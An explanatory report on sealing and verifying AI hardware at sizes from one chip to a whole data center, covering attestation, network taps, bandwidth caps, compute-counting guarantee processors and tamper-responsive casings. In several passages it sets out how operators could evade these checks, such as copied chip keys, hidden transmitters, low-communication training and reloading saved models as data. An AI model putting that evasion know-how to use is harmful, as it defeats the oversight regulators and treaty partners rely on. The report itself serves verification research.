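# How large a unit of AI hardware to seal and verify, from one chip to a whole data center

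## What a verification enclosure is and the sizes it can take

A verification enclosure is a guarded boundary around AI hardware that lets an outsider check what is inside and what passes in and out. It combines physical barriers and monitoring, such as a sealed case, a locked room, or cameras on the door, with devices on the cables that record digital traffic. The boundary can surround a single processor or a building that holds a hundred thousand of them, and the answers to most practical questions depend on its size.

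Verification is needed because compliance with most AI rules is not independently checked. The European Union's AI Act, for example, places extra duties on general-purpose models whose training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. (Training is the long computation that produces a model; running the finished model to answer requests is called inference.) *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) found that all the rules it examined in the European Union, the United States and the United Kingdom relied on figures that companies report about themselves. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) argues that such reports do not replace outside verification.

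Between rival states the gap matters more. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) argue in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* that a state may refuse to limit its own AI development if it cannot tell whether others are doing the same, since one-sided restraint could leave it behind. So far the United States and China have agreed on little that anyone could check. In September 2026 they set up a regular dialogue and a channel for AI incidents (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*), while the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, warned against any drift toward global governance. In November their presidents agreed that humans should stay in charge of military AI, but neither side has explained how that will work, according to Udinmwen (2026) in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. Some pressure for firmer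 tools comes from industry. On 28 July 2026 leading figures from the major AI developers asked the US government to support work on ways to pace AI development, according to the firm Amodo in *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*.

In this field, the prover is the party that owns or runs the hardware and must show that it follows the rule, and the verifier is the party that checks the prover's claims. Under a national law, the prover might be a cloud company and the verifier a regulator. Under a treaty, each state would usually be both. The prover wants to show compliance without revealing anything else, because the same machines may hold trade secrets, customers' data or military plans.

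Verification enclosures go around hardware because a chip is a physical object, which makes controls on it easier to verify than controls on data or algorithms. But *Verification for International AI Governance*, a 2025 University of Oxford report by Harack, Trager and colleagues, points out that there is no known way to image an advanced chip's tens of billions of transistors, spread over dozens of layers, without destroying the chip. A state therefore cannot prove that a finished chip is free of hidden modifications and still use it afterward. An enclosure largely avoids this problem. The two sides leave the chip unexamined, agree on a simpler box and simpler recording devices that both can inspect, and use those to check what the chip does.

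### The three jobs of an enclosure

The enclosure has to keep the verified hardware unchanged. Inspectors can establish which machines are in a room and how they are cabled together, but that finding is of little use if the operator can add chips or swap a network card the next day. Seals, cameras and entry controls keep the finding valid until the next inspection.

The enclosure also has to force all data entering or leaving it through links the verifier monitors. Harack and colleagues call this a digital perimeter, a boundary that data cannot cross without the verifier noticing. A forbidden computation is much less useful to a cheater who cannot get the result out. But the perimeter works only if the hardware inside has no other way to communicate, and small transmitters are easy to hide.

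Finally, the enclosure has to produce evidence that the verifier can believe. The verifier may suspect that the prover has rigged the recording device, while the prover may worry that the device leaks secrets. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes a device for a whole data center that reduces the traffic to short fingerprints and sends only those to the verifier. An optical splitter, a passive component that divides the light in two, sits on the fiber that carries the fingerprints. It gives the prover a copy of everything the verifier receives, so the prover can confirm that nothing else is leaving. The evidence can be judged later and elsewhere. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* assigns this task to separate facilities with no outside network connection.

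If an enclosure fails at any one of these jobs, it undermines the other two. Flawless records of one cable prove nothing if a second cable runs out through the floor. Without records, a sealed box shows only that nobody has opened it.

### From one chip to a data center

The smallest unit is the AI chip, a processor specialized for training and running models, such as a data-center GPU. A circuit board holds one or a few chips with their power supply and connectors. Boards go into a server, a complete computer often built as a tray that slides into a cabinet. Servers with eight chips are common. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026), for example, cites measurements on a machine with eight Nvidia H100 GPUs.

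A rack is a cabinet of servers, and Nvidia now sells a rack-sized machine with 72 GPUs that work as one. Harack and colleagues use "pod" to mean dozens to hundreds of chips that an operator intends to use together on one task. A pod may fill one rack or several. They also describe a movable shipping container that would hold one or more pods. The next sizes up are the hall, which is a large room of racks within a data center, and the data center itself. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) equates a site that draws 10 megawatts with about 10,000 H100s.

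An imaginary site makes the sizes easier to compare. Its operator has declared it to the verifier, and it holds 100,000 AI chips in 1,389 racks of up to 72 chips each. That is roughly half a percent of the 20.2 million frontier AI chips that Koopmanschap and Barten count worldwide. By their ratio, the site would draw about 100 megawatts if its chips were H100s. Cankaya and colleagues aim their design at sites of about this size or larger.

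| Boundary around | AI chips inside | Enclosures needed for 100,000 chips |
|---|---|---|
| One chip | 1 | 100,000 |
| Circuit board | 1 to 4 (assumed) | 25,000 to 100,000 |
| Server | 8 | 12,500 |
| Rack, or a pod of one rack | 72 | 1,389 |
| Container | 288 (assumed: four racks) | 348 |
| Hall | about 10,000 (assumed: ten halls) | 10 |
| Data center | 100,000 | 1 |

The rows for boards, containers and halls are only illustrative, because these units have no standard chip count. Whatever the exact counts, going down the table leaves fewer boundaries to build, seal and inspect, and more activity inside each one that no device records. The enormous volume of data that chips exchange all crosses a boundary if every chip is enclosed separately, but none of it does if a single boundary surrounds the building.

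### Seals, keys and fingerprints

Engineers use three terms for a device's protections against being opened. Tamper resistance makes the device hard to get into. Entrust's *Physical Security*, a manual for a commercial device that stores cryptographic keys, gives the example of a circuit buried in epoxy, which an attacker must remove to reach the circuit. Tamper evidence means that an intrusion leaves a mark. The same Entrust device has a security seal on its case, and Harack and colleagues mention a cheaper method, adhesive glitter. The flakes settle in a random pattern over a joint or a screw, an inspector photographs them, and a different pattern at the next visit reveals the intrusion. Tamper response means that the device reacts to an intrusion, for example by erasing its keys when a sensor under the lid detects a drill.

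Harack and colleagues stress that none of this is easy when the intruder is a state with time and money. Ansari concludes that AI governance should aim for tamper evidence, which he sees as the standard in international nuclear inspections, instead of hardware that nobody can break into. That seems like the right target for a treaty, where the verifier mainly needs to know whether tampering occurred. It is less reassuring for a prover worried about theft, because detecting a break-in doesn't recover a stolen model.

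Attestation is a signed statement in which hardware identifies itself and the software it runs. A remote verifier sends a chip a random number. The chip sends back the number, its identity and a fingerprint of its software, all signed with a private key that only this chip holds. The signature shows which chip produced the reply, and the random number shows that the chip signed it after receiving the request.

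That private key is the chip's root of trust, meaning that everything else the chip reports can be trusted only if the key stays secret. The H100 has one built into its hardware. Anyone who copied the key could make an ordinary laptop give the right answers while the real chip did something else. This risk is a large part of the case for physical enclosures, since Nvidia did not intend the security features of the H100's generation to withstand sophisticated physical attacks.

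A commitment lets a prover show later that a record hasn't changed, without revealing the record when the commitment is made. The prover runs a file, such as the log of one day's computing, through a hash function, which turns data of any length into a short string. Changing a single letter of the log changes the string completely, and finding another log that yields the same string is infeasible in practice. The prover hands over the string and keeps the log. A year later, the verifier can ask for the log, compute the hash again and check that the strings match. In a treaty, the log would probably go to a secure facility that both sides trust, so that the verifier learned only the result.

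The verifier can ask for a random sample of the records instead of all of them. If a fraction p of the records is false and the verifier picks k at random, the chance of finding at least one false record is 1 − (1 − p)^k. Cankaya and colleagues give the example of 3,200 checks, which have a 96 percent chance of catching misreporting of 0.1 percent, however much traffic the site handles. Sampling works well only against cheating in bulk, since 3,200 random checks would miss a single false record among a million more than 99 times in 100. A commitment also proves only that a record has not changed since the prover committed to it. The watched links are meant to give the verifier separate evidence that the record was true and complete to begin with.

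### Declared and undeclared computing

Baker and colleagues divide verification into two tasks that are easy to confuse. One is to check that the declared uses of AI chips comply with the rules, and the other is to rule out undeclared uses. Each task has two parts, and the imaginary site shows how they differ.

Suppose the operator declares that 90,000 of the chips spent last month answering chatbot requests and that the other 10,000 stood idle. To check the declared use, the verifier has to establish that the named model produced the logged answers and has the properties the rule requires, such as a passing score on a safety test. To rule out undeclared use, the verifier has to confirm that the other 10,000 chips were idle and not training a new model. Even then, the operator could have another 5,000 chips in a warehouse it never mentioned.

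An enclosure helps with everything in this example except the warehouse. It can record what the 90,000 chips took in and sent out, provide data for testing the model, and show whether the supposedly idle racks exchanged data or drew power. No enclosure of any size helps with hidden sites, where a verifier must rely on other methods, such as tracking chips from the factory. Cankaya and colleagues therefore exclude hidden hardware from the scope of their design.

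### What separates a good size from a bad one

Cost, the most obvious measure, includes the enclosures and recording devices, the inspectors' time, and the computing lost when checks slow the machines or delay a repair. Coverage is the share of the relevant chips and activities for which there is evidence. A boundary that records everything entering and leaving a building covers all 100,000 chips, but its records may reveal little about which chips did what.

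Openings for cheating are the ways around the boundary that remain even when everything works as designed, such as a copied key, a concealed radio, or a chip exchanged during maintenance. Acceptability means that the owner is willing to live with what the arrangement reveals and interrupts, and that the verifier is willing to rely on it. A size can do well on three of these measures and still fail on the fourth. For example, putting glitter on every server is cheap and reveals no secrets, but it does not show what the server computes.

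### What exists at the end of 2026

Many of the parts are already in use. Nvidia's Hopper and Blackwell chips offer confidential computing, which hides code and data from the machine's operator, and attestation, which provides evidence of what is running. Cankaya and colleagues note that financial regulation and military networks already use optical taps, hardware hashing and methods for removing hidden messages from traffic. Ansari rates cloud companies' billing records and coarse monitoring of power use as deployable now. Nuclear arms control has long used seals, cameras and inspectors.

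The assembled systems are still at an early stage. The gateway that Cankaya and colleagues designed exists as a specification and a software simulation, which ran at about 39 megabits per second, while a typical link at the edge of a data center carries 100 gigabits per second, about 2,500 times as much. They point to existing equipment that does similar work at full speed, so closing the gap looks like an engineering problem, but the whole device still has to be built and tested. The company TamperSec is developing physical enclosures for AI hardware, according to a recruitment notice by jonathan h. Ansari cites an estimate that tamper-resistant counters inside the chip, which total up its operations, would take 18 months to four years to develop and four more years to spread widely. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) finds that full governance built into the chip is not yet available for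 most hardware. Harack and colleagues call their movable container highly speculative.

Baker and colleagues judged in 2025 that states could not yet verify rules on what data centers compute, but could do so after about five years of serious effort. They expected that technical checks, both inside and outside the chip, could still be circumvented until research made substantial progress. Little published since then suggests that this has fundamentally changed. In *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, dated 24 November, Shih, Song and colleagues (2026), a group of American, Chinese and other researchers, say that the available mechanisms vary in maturity and need more research and testing. David (in Somerville) (2026), who says he is not an expert, broadly agrees in *Recent work on AI workload verification & how it differs from Plan A*, published a week later. He writes that if states agreed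 now to halt training, they would probably have to switch off the data centers and check on one another with inspectors and satellites, and that the technical tools would allow the machines to run again.

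## Which size the rule and the workload call for

The first step in choosing a size is to write down what the verifier has to observe under the rule, and then to find the smallest boundary at which that evidence appears. Otherwise the parties may pay for enclosures that record a great deal and still miss the one fact in dispute. Five rules show the range:

- Declared chips must stay where their owner says they are.
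- No model may take more than a set amount of computation to train.
- Certain chips may run models but not train them.
- Only models on an approved list may run.
- Every model must pass agreed tests before deployment.

The location rule needs the least evidence. The verifier has to know which chips exist and that they haven't moved, but not what they compute. Baker and colleagues point out that a cap on how much hardware a state may own doesn't depend on use either.

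*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes two ways to check where chips are. Inspectors can count the chips in a building and install cameras to check that none are removed. Governments could start doing this immediately. Alternatively, each chip can answer signed messages from servers at known places around the world. Light travels 300 kilometers in a millisecond, so a reply that returns within one millisecond must come from a chip at most 150 kilometers away. An operator who delays the reply can only make the chip look farther away.

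The smallest workable boundary for this rule is therefore a single chip, provided nobody has copied its private key. A verifier that doubts the key can instead rely on a seal on the server or a camera on the door. The other four rules concern what the chips do, and a boundary can easily be too small for those rules.

### What a single chip reveals

Training and inference consist largely of the same arithmetic. An AI model is a set of very large grids of numbers called weights. To process a piece of text, the chips turn it into numbers and multiply them by one grid after another. In training they do the same, then run similar multiplications backward to work out how each weight should change. The list of proposed changes is called the gradient. Large models don't fit on one chip, so operators split them across several, and a chip may hold only a slice of each grid. It takes in numbers, multiplies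 them by its slice and passes the results on.

Petrie and Aarne (2025) warn in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* that each chip in isolation may appear to be doing standard matrix multiplication. A chatbot's reply differs from a step in a forbidden training run in where the inputs came from and where the results go next.

Knowing how much work each chip did also isn't enough to tell whether a training run exceeded a cap. Suppose an H100 sustains 4×10^14 useful operations per second in training, roughly 40 percent of its peak. The imaginary site of 100,000 chips would then reach 10^26 operations in about 29 days, while a single rack of 72 would need about 110 years. No single rack could break a cap of that size, so the verifier has to find out whether the racks worked together. Petrie and Aarne give the example of a developer who claims to use 80 percent of a site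 for inference and 20 percent for training, when the whole site is working on one training run. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) likewise argues that knowing which chips and network components are connected for a run helps to verify claims about its computation.

Single-chip enclosures can still work for such a rule, but each one has to report its chip's connections as well as its work, and someone has to combine the reports.

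### Requests and answers at the edge of a pod

The evidence becomes readable once the sealed unit is large enough to hold a complete running model. The chips inside still exchange partial results, but the user's request and the model's answer cross the outer link as tokens, the word fragments that language models process.

*The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, a research note by Cankaya last updated in April 2026, distinguishes three networks in an AI data center. The frontend network carries requests, answers and the operators' commands. The storage network carries training data and saved copies of models. The compute network carries the intermediate numbers that chips exchange while they work together on a task. The frontend network is the most useful for finding out what task the chips are performing, and it generally carries much less data than the other two.

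*A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* describes how a pod handles a request. The request enters over the frontend link, and the answer leaves the same way. A network tap fingerprints everything that passes, without separating the request from file transfers or administrators' sessions. The operator keeps the underlying data and writes a manifest that matches stretches of traffic to requests. If the verifier later challenges a stretch, secured computers reassemble the request, rerun the declared model on it and compare the new answer with the recorded one. A mismatch points to a false declaration or a technical fault.

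This is the evidence that the approved-models rule calls for. The rerun is essential because the operator's label could be false and an unapproved model can write equally fluent text. The rerun also makes smuggling harder, because an answer that must match the approved model's output has little room for another program's results. The evidence is weaker for other traffic on the link. Much frontend traffic is unrelated to running or training models, and the working paper does not establish how much of it an operator could explain in the same way.

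The enclosure has to hold at least one full copy of the model. Meta's openly available Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion weights, which take up about 810 gigabytes at 16 bits each. Eight H100s have 640 gigabytes of memory in total, so an eight-chip server is too small. If each server had its own enclosure, the links between enclosures would carry intermediate numbers as well as tokens. Scher and Thiergart suggest about 128 chips for efficient inference, and *A system overview* allows for pods of a few hundred. For a small model, one server may be enough.

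Verifying the rule on tests before deployment requires two pieces of evidence. One is the test result, which a single trusted enclosure can provide if it is large enough to run the model. The other is proof that the model now serving users is the one that passed. Without that proof, an operator could submit a cautious model and deploy a different one, or retrain the tested model afterward. The verifier therefore records a fingerprint of the model's weights when it is tested and checks for the same weights wherever the model runs. This requires one test pod, plus the approved-models check on every pod in service. Scher and Thiergart also point out that the science of testing models is still in its early stages, and no enclosure helps with that problem.

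### How much data inference and training send

The verifier may be able to check the inference-only rule by measuring the amount of traffic, without reading its contents. In a common form of large-scale training, many groups of chips each hold a copy of the model and work on their own share of the data. After every step, the groups combine their gradients to keep the copies identical. A gradient contains one number for every weight, so it is about as large as the model. In inference, each copy answers its own requests and doesn't need to exchange anything with the others.

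Scher and Thiergart compare the data rates of training and inference for a pod of 128 H100s and Llama 3.1 405B. One training step took 6.2 seconds, during which the pod would have to send a gradient of about 810 gigabytes and receive another, or about 131 gigabytes per second in each direction. For inference, they scale a measured 5,000 input tokens per second on 16 chips up to 40,000 on 128. At 17 bits per token, this is 85 kilobytes per second, about 1.5 million times less than for training.

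*De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* (Sarbakysh and Moskvin, 2026) reports a test on two machines with two A100 chips each. In one comparison, training sent an average of about 1 gigabyte per second between the machines, while inference sent about 10 kilobytes per second. Generating images produced bursts of up to 700 kilobytes per second, still far below training. This was a very small test, but the result agrees with the theory that training sends far more data between machines than inference does.

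They also estimate that a unit of 72 current chips running DeepSeek-R1, a model with 671 billion weights, needs about 1.4 megabytes per second for its tokens. At that rate, the 1,389 racks of the imaginary site would together need about 16 gigabits per second, which one 100-gigabit link could carry. Training Llama on a single 128-chip pod would fill ten such links.

A verifier can exploit this gap by capping the speed of each pod's outer link. Scher and Thiergart propose an illustrative cap of 1 megabit per second. Loading Llama at that speed would take about 75 days, so they suggest a switch that occasionally restores full speed, for example once every 48 hours. The verifier would then have to ensure that nobody exchanged gradients during the full-speed periods. The cap would also need regular revision, since Sarbakysh and Moskvin's estimate for a modern 72-chip unit is already more than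 ten times the proposed limit.

The more serious threat is training that communicates less. Developers can let each pod train alone for hundreds of steps before it shares anything, and compress what it shares. When Sarbakysh and Moskvin tried DiLoCo, with one exchange every 500 steps, traffic fell from over 10 terabytes to about 100 gigabytes. They conclude that a bandwidth limit can withstand this reduction. Scher and Thiergart think a ten-thousandfold reduction is likely possible if developers combine such techniques, which also make it easier to spread training over several sites. That would lower the DeepSeek-R1 training estimate to about 26 megabytes per second, less than 20 times what inference needs. A cap could still separate training from inference, but with a much smaller margin than the original figures suggest.

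A check based on traffic volume also has a maximum unit size. If the boundary contains enough chips to train a large model, the gradients never cross it and the outer link carries little traffic. A whole building could train on data generated inside it while sending very little out. A pod is therefore a better unit than a data center for this check.

Baker and colleagues consider the distinction between training and inference too coarse for most of the rules they study, partly because developers may increasingly train models on text that other models have written. Writing that text is inference, so a rack limited to inference could comply with the rule and still produce training data for a forbidden model.

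### Following the data over faster links

When a rule allows training but limits it, the verifier has to account for the gradients. One option is to draw the boundary around the whole cluster of chips that train the model together, so that the gradients stay inside. The other is to keep the enclosures small and tap the links between them. *A system overview* describes the same two options and says that taps on those links would probably have to record random samples.

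The difficulty of sealing and verifying a unit depends on how close its boundary is to the processor, because connections nearer the processor carry more data. On an H100, data moves between the processor and its memory at about 3 terabytes per second. NVLink, Nvidia's connection between neighboring chips, carries 900 gigabytes per second, and PCIe, the connection toward the wider network, carries 128.

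Nvidia's B200 has about 8 terabytes per second of memory bandwidth and 1.8 terabytes per second of NVLink bandwidth, while its ConnectX-8 network card handles 100 gigabytes (800 gigabits) per second. Cankaya reports that existing taps can process traffic at the network card's speed, but NVLink is 18 times as fast. NVLink is also proprietary, and the memory sits in the same package as the processor, so Baker and colleagues expect chip-level taps to be very difficult. Even at the network card's speed, a complete recording would fill a one-terabyte drive every ten seconds. Cankaya puts the cost of optical taps on internal links at roughly 0.2 to 1.5 percent of the data center's cost, against less than 0.01 percent for taps on its external links.

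Small enclosures also require encryption, because data that leaves an enclosure travels over wires the operator can reach. Encryption prevents anyone from reading or altering the data on the way, and it lets the enclosures control which chips can use it.

Petrie and Aarne estimate how much work this would be for an H100. AES-256, a standard encryption method, takes about 50 operations per byte, and checking that nobody has altered the data brings the total to about 75. The chip can perform 1.98×10^15 simple integer operations per second. The share of its capacity that encryption would use is therefore:

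share = bytes per second × 75 ÷ (1.98×10^15)

For the memory link, this is 3×10^12 × 75 ÷ (1.98×10^15), or about 11 percent. (The published calculation for PCIe repeats the memory speed by mistake, but 128 gigabytes per second gives the stated result of 0.5 percent.)

| H100 link | Speed | Boundary that the data crosses | Capacity needed for encryption | Equivalent at the 100,000-chip site |
|---|---|---|---|---|
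| Memory | about 3 TB/s | Around the processor alone, without its memory | 11% | about 11,400 chips |
| NVLink | 900 GB/s | Around one chip with its memory | 3% | about 3,400 chips |
| PCIe | 128 GB/s | Around a server | 0.5% | about 500 chips |

These are order-of-magnitude figures, and dedicated encryption circuits, which many network cards already contain, could lower the burden. The figures give a good reason not to separate a processor from its memory. The case against enclosing single chips is weaker, since 3 percent might be tolerable in exchange for better evidence.

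### Counting operations across many enclosures

Petrie and Aarne also propose a way to check a training cap without one huge boundary. Each enclosure contains a guarantee processor, a small auditable processor that all incoming and outgoing data must pass through. It counts its own chip's operations and logs the operations used to produce any data the chip receives.

The obvious approach, a single running total, counts some work twice. Suppose chip A performs 2,000 operations and sends the result to chip B, which performs 1,000 more and sends it back. B reports a total of 3,000. If A adds that to its own 2,000, it arrives at 5,000, although the two chips performed only 3,000. The proposed method avoids this by keeping a separate entry for every chip:

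1. The operator switches each chip off and on again to clear its memory. The guarantee processor then chooses a new session number and sets its count to zero.
2. Whenever the chip sends data, the guarantee processor attaches its whole log, which lists every contributing chip's session number and count.
3. The receiving guarantee processor adds any new session numbers to its own log. For those already there, it keeps the higher count.
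4. When a finished model leaves the cluster, it carries a signed copy of the log. The sum of the entries is the amount of computation that could have influenced the model.

In the example, A's log now lists 2,000 for A and 1,000 for B, which gives the correct total. Each entry is about 30 bytes, so a log for 100,000 chips would be about 3 megabytes, tiny compared with an 810-gigabyte gradient.

A chip can keep computing while it sends a long message, so its count may be out of date before the message ends. The guarantee processor therefore adds an allowance to the count in advance and stops the transmission if the chip exceeds that allowance. The error doesn't build up, because the receiver keeps the highest count instead of adding counts together.

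The result only approximates what went into a model. A chip's count includes everything it has done since its last restart, so unrelated earlier work could use up part of the cap. The log also leaves out work that a chip never passes on, such as failed attempts to generate training examples. The total is only as reliable as the count on each chip, which might come from the chip's own counters, its program code or its power use.

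### Results passed off as outside data

The restart that clears the log also creates a loophole. An operator could train a model up to the cap, save it, restart the chips and load the saved model as if it were new training data. Two clusters could also work on one model at the same time and pass each other their results as ordinary input.

A limit on the amount of outside data would not solve this, because any limit high enough for a normal training set would also let in a whole model. At 17 bits per token, a trillion tokens of training text take up about 2 terabytes, more than twice the size of Llama 3.1 405B.

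Petrie and Aarne suggest audits as one remedy. The guarantee processor logs the amount of incoming data and a fingerprint of all of it. An auditor inspects the same data, perhaps by tracing the sources of random samples, and confirms that people produced it. The verifier then checks that the fingerprint of the audited data matches the one in the log. Audits address the problem directly, but they take a lot of work, and developers who legitimately train on text from other models would presumably also have to account for the computation behind that text.

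Their other remedy is a delay, in which data may enter only after its fingerprint has been on record for a set time, for example in a public blockchain. They calculate that with a cap of 10^26 operations and a three-month wait, reaching 10^27 would take ten restarts and at least 30 months. Against clusters that secretly work in parallel, a delay of a few seconds might be enough, because they have to exchange results so often. With a delay, nobody has to judge the content of the data, but it only slows a cheater down. Chatbot users also could not wait three months for an answer, so small amounts of data would have to enter without the delay, with a running record to stop them from adding up.

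The size of the enclosure affects how much incoming data needs an explanation. If each chip has its own enclosure, the site's storage servers are outside it, so a saved model needs its signed log when it returns to a chip. If one enclosure surrounds the cluster and its storage, only data from outside that enclosure needs an explanation.

### The smallest workable size for each rule

A pod is large enough for every rule except the cap on training, so it is a sensible starting point when an agreement combines several rules. The cap requires either a much larger boundary or a guarantee processor in every small boundary.

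| Rule | What the verifier must see | Smallest workable size | Main condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips stay where declared | Each chip's identity and location | One chip | The chip's key stays secret; otherwise, seals or cameras around a larger unit |
| Cap on training compute | All operations behind a model, across every chip involved | The whole training cluster, or one chip if every chip in the run has a guarantee processor | Audits or delays for outside data |
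| Inference only | The amount of data passing between groups of chips | A pod with a capped outer link | No hidden links, and too few chips inside to train a large model |
| Approved models only | Requests, answers and matching reruns | A pod, or a server if the model fits | The operator can explain the other traffic |
| Tests before deployment | A test result and proof that the same model is in use | A pod, or a server if the model fits, for the test and for each running copy | The weights in use match the tested ones |

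## Enclosing a single chip or circuit board

A boundary around one AI chip is enough to verify a rule about where chips are. It is also enough to verify a cap on training if every chip has its own guarantee processor. In both cases, the verifier depends on keys staying secret, and the hypothetical site has at least 100,000 of them. AI chips already have some protection for such keys. However, chipmakers designed it mainly for cloud customers who want to keep their data from the cloud company, and the verifier's problem is slightly different.

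### The protections already in AI chips

Secure boot controls which software a chip can start with. A small program that the manufacturer built permanently into the chip checks the digital signature on the first piece of firmware, the low-level software that operates the hardware. That firmware checks the next piece before running it, and so on. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) explains that on Nvidia's recent chips, only firmware Nvidia has signed can run, and nothing can alter it until the chip restarts.

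Baker and colleagues treat secure boot as the only indispensable feature for verification inside the chip. Firmware constrains everything the chip does later, so approved firmware that logs every task would give the verifier a complete log. The manufacturer normally decides which firmware to approve, but Baker and colleagues think it may be feasible to transfer that decision to a verifier.

Attestation lets an outsider check the result of the chip's startup. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2025) describes how this works on the H100, based on intercepted traffic between Nvidia's software and the chip. At startup, the chip combines its built-in secret key with measurements of its firmware to produce an attestation key, which it uses to sign a report. The report contains 64 measurements, which the verifier compares with reference values from Nvidia. The verifier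 also checks with an Nvidia service whether the company has revoked any of the certificates that authenticate the chip. A verifier that distrusts Nvidia, or suspects the US government of influencing the company, therefore has little reason to believe the report.

The attestation report also describes the chip's firmware and settings but not the computations it runs. According to NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down*, attestation typically happens once, at startup. A chip could pass and then train a forbidden model for a month while running genuine firmware.

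To cover the work as well, software can sign a record of the programs and data it loads. Petrie and Aarne name Mithril Security and EQTY Lab as companies developing such records. An auditor who receives the full logs can check them against the signatures and confirm that a declared training run took place as described. However, the owner can run other work without the record-keeping software. Baker and colleagues outline a version that would record every task, but it requires secure boot that the owner cannot switch off.

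Confidential computing protects data while it is being processed. The customer's program runs in an isolated part of the server's main processor, or CPU, which encrypts the data it sends to the GPU. The GPU decrypts the data internally and blocks the rest of the server from reading it. Gu and colleagues tested this block on an H100 by reading about 4.2 million locations that the host computer can normally query. With confidential computing on, 99.78 percent returned zero. Another 1,042 still returned values, and Nvidia has not published what they mean. The researchers also found that some control information travels unencrypted. They could not assess one of the six data paths they identified because its software is closed-source.

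Nvidia tested confidential computing on a Blackwell machine running a language model with 397 billion weights. Across 14 tests, it reduced output by 1 to 7.5 percent, or about 4 percent on average. A 4 percent loss across the whole imaginary site would be like switching off 4,000 chips. When several of the older Hopper chips work together in this mode, the NVLink traffic between them is unencrypted, which matters if the boundary encloses only one chip. Blackwell encrypts this traffic for up to eight chips, and Nvidia's *Confidential AI Solutions* describes protection for a whole rack of the newer Vera Rubin chips.

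The technology is already useful between parties that both trust the manufacturer. Lawfare describes a demonstration in which the nonprofit OpenMined, the UK AI Security Institute and Anthropic inspected a piece of code together and ran it on private data from more than one organization. None of them had to show the others its data.

Confidential computing can interfere with verification, however. In its full mode, it disables the performance counters that track what the chip is doing, because an attacker could infer secrets from them. It also stops other companies' devices from reading the chip's memory. Petrie and Aarne list the counters and the memory as possible evidence for a guarantee processor, so Nvidia would probably have to create an exception for the verifier's equipment.

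### A guarantee processor on the only path into the chip

Petrie and Aarne propose moving the checking into separate hardware. Their design, flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (flexHEG), puts a guarantee processor and the AI chip together in a sealed casing. The rules are software, which the parties can update later only if enough of the stakeholders named in advance approve. ARIA, the British government's agency for ambitious research, commissioned the work.

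In the most robust version, the guarantee processor controls an interlock, a component on the only path by which data and instructions can enter or leave the AI chip. Nobody has to trust the AI chip, because even if it had a hidden flaw, any forbidden data would still have to pass through the interlock.

Since a large model needs many chips, the enclosures also have to form groups that the owner cannot secretly extend:

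1. The operator declares which enclosures will send data to which others.
2. Each guarantee processor looks up the public keys of the enclosures on its list. In a stricter version, it must first obtain permission from an outside authority.
3. It creates a random session key and sends it in encrypted form to the listed enclosures only.
4. The interlock encrypts all outgoing data with the session key, so that any other device receives gibberish.

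The stricter version gives the verifier a record of every group of chips before the work begins. However, to reduce overhead, each sender in the protocol uses the same session key for all its receivers, so an attacker who broke into one enclosure could read and forge the traffic of every chip that sends data to it. Petrie and Aarne suggest that senders occasionally sign what they have sent with their private keys, which would expose forgery but would not stop the attacker from reading the traffic.

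An interlock records what enters and leaves, but not the calculation in between. The guarantee processor could check that calculation by repeating a small sample of the chip's work. A Blackwell chip has 192 main computing units, so checking the work of one of them would take about 1/192 of the chip's computing power. That is about half a percent, which is a lot for a processor that is supposed to be simple enough to audit.

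The interlock could be part of the AI chip itself, a small companion chip in the same package, part of the memory, or a separate device on the network side. The closer it is to the processor, the more the chip's manufacturer has to help. The easiest option for existing machines is to replace the network card. Data-center operators can already buy that part from a different supplier, and Amazon uses its own network cards as a security boundary between customers.

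But data also reaches a chip over NVLink and from the CPU, not just through the network card. For the interlock to intercept all of it, the casing must enclose all the chips that NVLink joins, along with their CPUs. On Nvidia's 72-chip machines, that is the whole rack. The version of flexHEG that is easiest to retrofit therefore has to enclose more than a single chip.

### How a casing detects entry and responds

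A casing around a chip or board can contain a mesh, a fine conductor that winds back and forth through the walls. A circuit measures the mesh's electrical resistance or its capacitance (its ability to store charge). Drilling or cutting through a wall changes the measurement and sets off an alarm. The circuit needs a battery to keep working while the machine is unplugged.

A physically unclonable function, or PUF, doesn't need a battery. No two manufactured casings are exactly alike, and a PUF converts their tiny electrical differences into a secret key. The device measures the casing each time it needs the key, instead of storing the key. Cutting the casing open changes the measurements, so the device can no longer recover the key to sign attestations or decrypt its data. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* recommends exploring PUFs because they protect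 a device even when it is switched off.

Producing a key from a PUF may take seconds, while some attacks require a response within milliseconds, so a running device would need active sensors too. The key also passes through wires and temporary storage when the device uses it, and a well-equipped attacker might read it there. Petrie and Aarne suggest arranging the parts so that nobody can reach those wires without first destroying the PUF.

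Radio waves can also monitor the inside of the casing. A transmitter fills it with a weak signal, and a receiver measures how the walls and components reflect that signal. Inserting a tool changes the pattern. The prototype that Petrie and Aarne cited in April 2025 had been tested only with metal probes, so it is unclear how well it would detect plastic or ceramic ones. They suggest adding sensors for lasers, radiation, unusual voltages and sudden temperature changes, and letting several sensors trigger the alarm independently, so that an attacker couldn't get in by disabling just one.

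How the casing should respond to tampering depends on the agreement. If inspectors can visit and nobody needs to stop a violation immediately, tamper evidence is enough. It is simpler to build because it probably needs neither a battery nor a way to disable the chip. If the concern is theft, the device should erase its keys and data. It should also send a regular "all OK" signal, so that the verifier can investigate any enclosure that stops sending it.

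Some agreements might also require a rule to keep applying to a chip even if its owner openly leaves the agreement. The casing would then have to destroy the chip before the owner could remove it. Large capacitors could send a damaging voltage through the chip, and engineers could add them to existing designs. Alternatively, the manufacturer could scatter thousands or millions of antifuses through the chip. These tiny elements form a permanent connection when they receive a high voltage, which would make the chip unusable. The most experimental idea is to coat the chip with nanothermite, a material that burns extremely hot.

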